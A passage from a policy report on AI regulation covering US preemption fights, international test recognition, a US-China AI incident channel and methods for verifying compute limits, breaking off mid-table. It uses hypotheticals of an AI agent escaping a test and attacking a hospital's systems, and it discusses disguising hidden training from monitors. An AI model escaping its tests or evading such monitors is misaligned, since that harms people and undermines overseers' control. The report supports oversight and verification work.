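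Representative Trahan's November revision would make the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The revision raises the question of who decides which law is stricter. If a state required a brief report within three days and federal law required a full analysis within 15, a company could argue in court that the federal rule protects people better. Congress could avoid such lawsuits by letting states add requirements as long as companies can meet both the state and federal ones.

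*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a better example of real conflict, given by CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, at a debate on 1 December. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and issues such as deepfakes and fraud to the states. He opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

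Bullock proposes what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces a state's audit law only if it creates a federal audit in its place. He favours a federal law because the Commerce Department can write detailed rules and license auditors, which Illinois can't do nearly as well. But he points out that federal laws are much harder to pass than state ones, so a ceiling set in 2026 might remain long after it became too low. Combining one-to-one preemption with a floor would keep most of the benefit of a single rulebook at much less risk. If Obernolte insists on a ceiling, an expiry date would at least force Congress to revisit it.

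### Voters and states that want stricter rules

State legislators have mostly kept pursuing AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. New York and Connecticut both enacted AI laws in 2026 despite the December order, and Connecticut's governor signed his state's law after CCIA asked him to veto it. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia, whose bill the White House had helped stop, defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary that month with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast.

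Opinion surveys also suggest that a government can defend some delay to the public. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Respondents did not have to accept any actual delay, but the question did mention that tradeoff.

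The elections of November 2026 offer firmer but mixed evidence. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills and water rather than escaped agents, and the poll question did not separate these concerns.

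The new Democratic majorities can pass bills but can't easily override a Trump veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to write light-touch rules. Democrats could instead attach stricter rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill.

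### How governments can stop undercutting

The most powerful remedy is to make access to a large market conditional on compliance. The EU's AI Act does this, and Cooley points out that it binds importers and distributors as well as developers, so regulators have someone in Europe to hold responsible. The condition works as long as the market is worth more to developers than complying costs them. Developers sometimes decide that it isn't, or say so to pressure the regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Small markets have less power, but several can adopt the same condition together. Trade rules generally require a government to treat foreign and domestic sellers alike, so the condition must apply to its own companies too.

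A group of countries with similar rules can also recognise one another's tests. If Britain, Japan and the United States each required a 30-day test and ran them in turn, a developer would wait 90 days. With mutual recognition it would wait 30. The process would have four steps:

1. The governments agree on which dangers to test for and what counts as a failure.
2. Each inspects the others' testing institutes.
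3. Each accepts the others' reports instead of repeating the test.
4. Each keeps the right to retest a model or suspend recognition if an institute becomes careless.

Medicine regulators have done something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries one by one, and by July 2019 it could rely on all of them to inspect medicine factories. The second step matters most, because developers would otherwise take their models to the most lenient institute.

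Shared technical standards make these agreements possible. A standard can specify how many times testers repeat a task, which tools the model gets and whether its safety filters are on. Without a shared standard, two institutes could test the same model and disagree as widely as the banks did about the same loans. Standards bodies work slowly and companies supply many of their experts, so governments should publish interim tests in the meantime. The June draft of the American bill would have directed federal agencies to form alliances with friendly governments for this kind of work.

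National AI institutes have begun to test models together. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, launched a network in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, partly to find out where their methods differed. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The exercises mainly concern measurement, and the network cannot block a model's release.

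The last remedy is a conditional clause, which tightens or relaxes a duty when other countries act. A country might require a 30-day test before release once the countries that host four-fifths of frontier compute have adopted the same rule. This suits a government that would accept the rule if others did but fears adopting it alone, since the rule takes effect only after they act.

Experience with clauses that tie one government's rules to what other countries do is discouraging. Before 2010 the EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to the higher target. EU banking law lets the European Commission postpone the Basel rules on trading risks if other countries fall behind, and the Commission has used this power twice. Governments find it easier to decide that others have done too little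 than that they have done enough. A better clause would let an independent body decide whether other countries had met the condition, and would make any relaxation expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it.

### Results from the summits, the G7 and the UN

At the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California has since made this a legal requirement for large developers. The consensus weakened in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. More than 80 countries, again including China and the United States, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, but it contained no binding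 commitments. The summits' most useful product may be the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, published in 2025 and again in 2026.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a reporting framework for companies that follow its voluntary code of conduct. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they find and limit risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took part in the first round in April 2025. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but nobody audits the answers.

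The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is meant to summarise research every year without prescribing policy. It gives countries without frontier developers a source of advice that neither the United States nor China controls, but it has no right to inspect models or laboratories.

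None of these bodies has made a government keep a rule that it wanted to drop. The Basel Committee had no legal power over governments either, but its members controlled access to the financial markets in New York and London. The countries in the testing network could use their markets in the same way, but so far only the EU has done so.

### Signs that rules are eroding

Governments seldom announce that they are giving up on a rule. They are more likely to leave it on the books and make it matter less, so a watcher should track the following:

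| Sign | What to check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated delays | Whether a new date moves again, and whether ministers cite a rival's delay | The EU has moved its high-risk dates once |
| Exemptions for old products | How many systems go on sale just before a duty begins | High-risk systems sold in the EU before December 2027 mostly qualify |
| Unfunded regulators | Filled posts, budget and completed inspections | Some EU countries were late in setting up authorities |
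| Thresholds that outrun the models | The largest known training runs compared with the legal line | The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its line but not lower it |
| Rules without enforcement | Fines, orders and published investigations | The EU has been able to fine frontier developers only since August |

One postponement with a fixed date and a practical reason is weak evidence that the EU's rules are eroding. A second postponement for the same reason would be much stronger evidence, because the EU would have had 16 more months to finish its standards and staff its authorities.

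Thresholds need the closest attention because a change to one looks technical. If officials raised the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁸, the 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 93 times as much training compute to be covered. The law might then apply to no one, even though all its duties would remain in place.

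## Negotiating safety measures with a rival state

A government can use access to its market to influence foreign companies, but restraining a rival state's secret or military programmes requires that state's agreement. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in 2024. By December 2026 they had agreed on some general statements and a channel for reporting incidents, but had published almost nothing about how these would work.

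### What rivals can agree on without trust

Trust matters only when a state could gain by breaking its promise. When two ships meet at night, both captains want to avoid a collision, so they can rely on a rule about who turns, even if their countries are enemies. A joint pause in AI development is harder because a state may gain by racing while its rival pauses. In the earlier example with the lower risk, that gain was 30 points.

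| Measure | What each side gives up | Could the other side notice cheating? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Almost nothing | Yes | The two governments still use different names for the technology |
| Incident channel | Secrecy about some accidents | Often, if its own systems were hit | Agreed in principle |
| Exchange of testing practice | Some know-how | Partly, by trying the methods | Expected by the United States |
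| Limits on particular uses | Some military options | Rarely | General understandings, with no published rules |
| Limits on development | Speed | Only with inspection | None |

Even the easiest step can go wrong if the two governments use different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, reports that in September 2026 the White House announced a channel for "super intelligence" incidents, while the Chinese text used the term "AI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI, but some American legislators use it for systems far more capable than today's. An official could later argue that the channel doesn't cover a break-in by an ordinary AI agent. A one-page list of definitions would prevent this.

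China and the United States both benefit from sharing how they test AI models, because a badly tested model from either country can harm people in the other. Sharing is also risky, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains dangerous knowledge, and a rival can learn from a set of hacking tests which attacks the testers think are possible. The two countries could start with methods that reveal little about either side's abilities, such as how to isolate an AI agent during a test or detect that it has escaped. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from America's Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend bringing more technical experts into unofficial dialogues, where they can look for such methods without committing their governments.

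### The record since 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, partly to complain, the Americans about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. Camp and Bachman call the results of the early talks modest.

The most important result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments put it in writing. The promise was easy to make, since neither leader would want to hand that decision to a machine. It also leaves a large gap, because a human could still make the decision based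 on false information from an AI system. For example, a system could wrongly report incoming missiles when a president has only ten minutes to respond.

After Trump returned to office, he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Xi named AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, according to the Chinese account. They met again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit uses the vague phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, argued that the summit had at least moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The visit produced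 the dialogue and the incident channel.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

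Much of what the public knows about these meetings comes from one side:

| Claim from 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries will have an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| The leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | China "respects" the American wording |
| China also wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Trump said so before the September summit | Xi called for human control of AI |
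| The two countries will exchange testing practice | Bessent expects it | The September text mentions only an exchange of views |
| The leaders want minimum guardrails | Trump said so | Xi called for coordination against safety risks |
| Humans must take part in major military decisions | Bessent said so | Xi called for human control in general terms |

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports China's reply on the name, and Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports Trump's claim about leaving AI where it is. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's words in Shenzhen. None of the Chinese statements contradicts an American one. But a government can keep a vague promise without changing its behavior, and can more easily disown a promise that only the other side has announced.

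The military understanding is the weakest of these. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included it, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He wants the two countries to work through scenarios together in which AI errors start or worsen a war. That would be a sensible next step because officers could discuss invented scenarios without revealing real plans.

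Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce will probably be left to that meeting, so AI may get little time. In July, Patrick (2026) described in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* how the United States had cut back the wider G20 agenda. A joint text naming the contact points for the incident channel would be a better result than another statement of principle.

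### What an incident channel is for

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. Officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and have to guess whether it was deliberate. A prompt warning would help only if they could believe it.

Say the officials first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and after 20% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

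(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 13%.

If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 84%.

Once Washington and Beijing have a channel for warning each other about AI accidents, an accident that comes without a warning looks deliberate. This is dangerous if Washington gave no warning only because the company had not told it about the accident. If developers reported half of their accidents in time, Washington could warn Beijing of only 45% of all accidents, and the other 55% would look like attacks to officials who still expected a warning.

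Each state therefore needs reporting duties at home before it can run a channel abroad. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, made the same point to VOA. The United States still has no such federal duty. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, often within hours, and it sorts them into four grades. Beijing should therefore learn quickly of a break-in at a Chinese hospital, but the duty may not cover a Chinese developer whose AI agent has damaged only somebody else's network.

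### What should trigger a notice

American analysts disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would require a notice under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's, since the agent caused no serious harm.

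A low threshold gives earlier warning and keeps the staff in practice, but it could bury them in trivial reports. A high one makes each notice important, but the channel might go unused for years and then fail when it was needed. Grading the incidents avoids having to choose. One possible scheme would be:

| Level | Example | Who makes contact | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent reads files on a foreign server and does no serious harm | Technical staff | 72 hours |
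| 2 | An agent disrupts a hospital, or copies itself to servers in the other country | Duty officers, who alert ministers | 4 hours |
| 3 | An incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure | National leaders | Immediately |

The third level follows advice from Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, that messages about such incidents should reach the leaders quickly. She distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits accidents best, because the sender has a reason to tell the truth. Governments could also use it to warn each other about criminals who attack both countries, but no government will use it to announce its own cyber operations.

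### Sending the notice and protecting secrets

In the hospital example, which belongs at level 2, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The developer stops the agent if it can, saves the logs and calls the national authority.
2. An engineer on duty at the authority confirms the main facts and sets the level.
3. The authority sends a short written notice within four hours of learning of the incident.
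4. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges it and tells the hospital how to block the agent.
5. The American authority reports any change at once, and explains the cause within a few weeks.
6. Staff from both countries review all notices twice a year and correct the procedure.

The notice should give the time of the incident, the systems affected, the internet addresses the agent is using, whether it is still running and how to stop it. It should also state that nobody ordered the attack. It does not need to include the model's weights, training methods or test scores, which the hospital could not use.

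Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. They would need legal authority to get information from companies, which America's CAISI lacks. They would also need to be on duty at all hours, because an AI agent can do a great deal before anyone responds. Australia lost almost 36 hours because nobody read OpenAI's email.

Secrecy is a harder problem, and Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on it. If the agent broke in through an unknown software flaw, a full report would show the other country how to attack anyone with the same software. The first notice should therefore explain how to block the agent, and the sender should describe the flaw only after the software's maker has released a fix. Both sides could promise not to publish notices without consent and not to treat them as admissions of legal liability.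 Nobody could check a promise to keep notices from the intelligence services, so each government should write every notice assuming that spies will read it.

### What made the Cold War precedents work

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened in August 1963. The "hotline" was a pair of teleprinters, because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis.

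The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. A notice about an escaped AI agent would similarly explain a frightening event before the other side acts on its own guess.

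The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another, and several had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of one another's formations, to refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and to give advance notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. It did not limit the size of either navy, its weapons or where it sailed. Neither side had to accept inspections, because a captain could see for himself whether another ship was breaking the rules.

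Naval officers met every year to review the incidents in private. They had a professional interest in keeping their crews alive and knew which complaints were reasonable. The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and most of the tension of the 1980s. It did not end every dispute, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

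The United States and China have a weaker version, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. China suspended its meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The two countries also had a defence telephone link, but China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If one side closes a channel in protest, it may be unavailable when the danger is greatest.

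Military contacts have since recovered. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes two rounds of maritime talks this year and a crisis communication meeting in Washington in November. But according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a planned memorandum on preventing military accidents is moving slowly because American officials disagree about it.

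An AI channel could copy the frequent tests, the narrow subject and the private reviews. It would also need a written promise to keep technical staff in contact during political disputes. China or the United States might still break that promise, but the other side would at least know that the silence was more than a missed call. AI differs from the naval case because a ship's captain can identify the vessel in front of him, whereas Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it. An AI channel would therefore depend much more on the sender's honesty.

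### Trading technology for restraint

None of these measures slows anyone down. A country that is behind has little reason to give up dangerous research unless it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, models a bargain in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the country behind stays out of the most dangerous work in exchange.

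The model has two players who accumulate knowledge over time, though neither can predict when a discovery will come. Most advances bring an immediate benefit, but some turn out to harm both players. The first player to reach a "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In every period, each player decides whether to do research and whether to share what it knows.

When winning is worth a lot, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In a simplified example with invented numbers, winning is worth 100 points and the leader loses 15 points of advantage by sharing. A smaller package would not be worth negotiating. In return for sharing, the leader gains the chance of winning that the laggard gives up.

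| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning if it races | Value of racing to the laggard | Value of the shared technology to the laggard | Leader's gain from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 45% | 45 | 10 | 45 | Laggard refuses |
| 8 months | 25% | 25 | 30 | 25 | Both accept |
| 24 months | 3% | 3 | 60 | 3 | Leader refuses |

A laggard that is nearly level with the leader has little reason to accept a deal, because it has a good chance of winning and little to learn from the leader. One that is far behind would gladly accept a deal, but the leader isn't worried enough about it to make the concessions it would require. The laggard may then continue dangerous research because smaller advances along the way are useful to it. Stafford and Trager find that if those advances are worth little, the leader can persuade a distant laggard to stay out of the race.

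Sharing knowledge with the laggard works better than paying it in cash. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it will refuse the deal from the start. Shared knowledge solves this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The two players also avoid paying for the same discoveries twice, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested.

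The bargain can still work even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

Stafford and Trager draw a parallel with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the civilian help and to alliances that protected some of the countries. Critics reply that civilian programmes gave some states knowledge they could use for weapons.

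This last problem would be worse with AI. A power station and a bomb need different equipment, but the same improvement in training might make a model better at both medicine and hacking. The United States could share finished medical models or safety tools with less risk than training methods, though China might not value these enough to give anything up in return. It has ordered few of the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy, so access to older chips may not tempt it much either. The current gap of perhaps four to eight months might suit such a bargain, but the politics are unfavorable. Trump has said he does not want to share America's technological lead, and a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

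### Whether the talks are worth having

Sceptics fear that a rival will use talks to buy time. China could ask the United States to hold back new export controls while negotiators make progress, and then make sure that progress is slow. The United States can avoid this by refusing to link export controls to the talks. It did so at least once, when it tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Deadlines also help. If the two governments set a date for the first test message, each will quickly know whether the other is serious.

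Talks can also help a rival collect intelligence. An American engineer who explains how to test a model for hacking skills may reveal what American models can do, and the Chinese side may ask questions to find out more. But Chinese officials would face the same risk, and each government can prepare its experts and leave out those who know the most sensitive secrets. An incident notice carries less risk because the victim already knows part of what it contains.

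The complaint that the talks do nothing to slow AI development is harder to answer. Trump opposes international limits on development, and neither government has offered to slow down. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the modest September results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows, VOA reports. One danger is that leaders will cite the channel as proof that they have dealt with the risk.

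McGuire nevertheless thinks that dialogue could help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence. That confidence could matter a good deal for later agreements. In the earlier example with the higher risk, a state should pause only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will, so talks that raised its confidence from 70% to 80% would make pausing its best choice. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

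After a few months, it will be easy to tell whether the two governments are using the channel. If they have neither named contact points nor exchanged test messages by the middle of 2027, they have not put it into practice. It would be a worse sign if one government knew about an incident and the other learned of it from a newspaper.

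## Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

A state that has agreed to pause its AI development may gain by secretly carrying on, so each side needs a way to check on the other. In the earlier lower-risk example, a penalty of just over 30 points deterred cheating, but it would have to exceed 60 if there were only an even chance of detection. Roussel and colleagues say the lack of verification is one practical obstacle to the moratorium they modelled. The American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel also have no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

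### What inspectors can and cannot see

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile silos because silos are large, fixed and useful for little else. A trained AI model is only a file, and one with 300 billion parameters takes up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that deletes a model may still have a copy, whereas it would have to build a new missile to replace one it had destroyed.

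Inspectors can fairly easily observe the physical side of AI, including chips, buildings, power use and staff numbers. They will have much more trouble learning which training methods a laboratory uses, whether another copy of a model exists, or what a computation is for. For example, a data centre uses about as much electricity to train a model to design medicines as to train one to find software flaws.

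A treaty therefore needs rules about things inspectors can measure. Nobody can verify a promise not to build dangerous AI, but inspectors inside a data centre can check whether a country has stayed within a limit on training compute. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars, examines how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Such claims may not cover the whole goal, since a country could respect a compute limit and still build something dangerous with better methods.

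The proposed methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it reveals | Access needed | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where chips should be | Chip factories and data centres | Proposed |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | None | In use |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Utility records | Usable if utilities cooperate |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips, records of their work | Entry to the site | Long used for weapons, not yet for AI treaties |
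| Current probes | Whether a chip is training a model | The machine itself | Tried on single chips |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a site | The site's cables | Designed but not built |
| Security features in chips | A record of what the chip ran | Chip design | Some on sale, not yet secure enough |
| Informants and interviews | Plans and hidden sites | Willing staff | Available now |

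### Counting chips and finding data centres

Under a chip register, manufacturers would give every AI chip an identity number, and owners would report where they installed it. Inspectors could then check the register against the installed chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

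A register does not cover chips that companies bought before it began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but the data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining chips but would still have about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

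Satellites can find a data centre with 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers, which other buildings that small rarely have. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The 10-megawatt limit comes from this test alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller centres.

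Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and a foreign inspector can't see the records unless the utility cooperates.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can check whether its declared work accounts for its capacity. A centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, performs about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the operator's records show only 0.90 × 10²⁵, then 0.14 × 10²⁵ operations are unexplained. But if the chips ran at 35%, the records account for nearly all the work, so inspectors need good measurements of how hard the chips worked. They can also rerun a random part of the declared training to see whether they get the same result.

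Researchers have begun to test devices that would make such checks easier. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Training leaves a recognisable trace because the chip's power use dips briefly each time it updates the model's parameters. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not analysed before. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The software still detected at least 99% of the training in three cases. In the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, and an extra test raised this to at least 98%.

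Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used one H200, but his software learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Without one, the software may raise constant alarms or miss hidden training. Inspectors can expose some of these faults by testing the software on work that they know to be training.

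One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate per chip, inspectors of a data centre with 10,000 chips would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine signals from many chips before acting. Kimpson's test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, whereas frontier developers train on many thousands of chips at once.

Chips report some of this information themselves. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training from such readings with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. The method is cheap because it needs no new equipment. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so a rival state could not rely on them alone.

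Other devices have been proposed but not built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable into and out of a data centre. Each tap would compute a short digital fingerprint of the passing data. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint and have it checked at a secure facility. The designers think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

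A probe that recognises training may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less clear as developers make finished models more capable by giving them more compute. A treaty that limited only training would then miss a growing part of the danger.

Until verification devices improve, governments can compensate by giving each other's inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technology that does not exist yet. The drawback is that a country must let foreign inspectors into its most sensitive laboratories.

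### Protected informants

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. They judge that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers, but that whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to use.

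A large secret project is vulnerable to informants because so many people know about it. If 500 people know of a violation and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. The 0.5% figure is a guess, and would be far lower in a state that imprisons informants or their families. A treaty could raise the chance of reporting by letting staff contact inspectors privately and offering safe residence abroad to anyone who does.

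### Proposed treaties on advanced AI

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would need this kind of checking. One of the strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would move AI chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off. The treaty's technical body could also limit the speed of connections between chips, which would allow running trained models but make large-scale training difficult.

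Koopmanschap and Barten compare the compute limits in four proposals. The institute's draft would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of the amount at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues propose 10²⁷, as does Anthony Aguirre.

A lower limit gives more protection but is harder to check. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellite images would therefore help considerably in checking compliance with the highest limit, while the lowest would require a nearly complete chip register.

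Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, let inspectors count its chips, and train models only in audited data centres.

### How long a violation could last

Suppose inspectors visit a random tenth of the declared sites each month and always detect any violation there. If one site breaks the agreement continuously, they have a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance of finding it within a year, and finding it takes ten months on average. Because they choose at random each time, they may inspect the same site two months in a row.

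Ten months is a long time in AI. At the recent pace, the best models gain about 12 points on Epoch's index in that time, more than twice the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American model in July 2026. A single secret site would probably progress more slowly because it would have only part of the country's chips. More visits shorten the time available:

| Sites visited each month | Chance of detection within a year | Average time to detection | Frontier progress in that time |
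|---|---|---|---|
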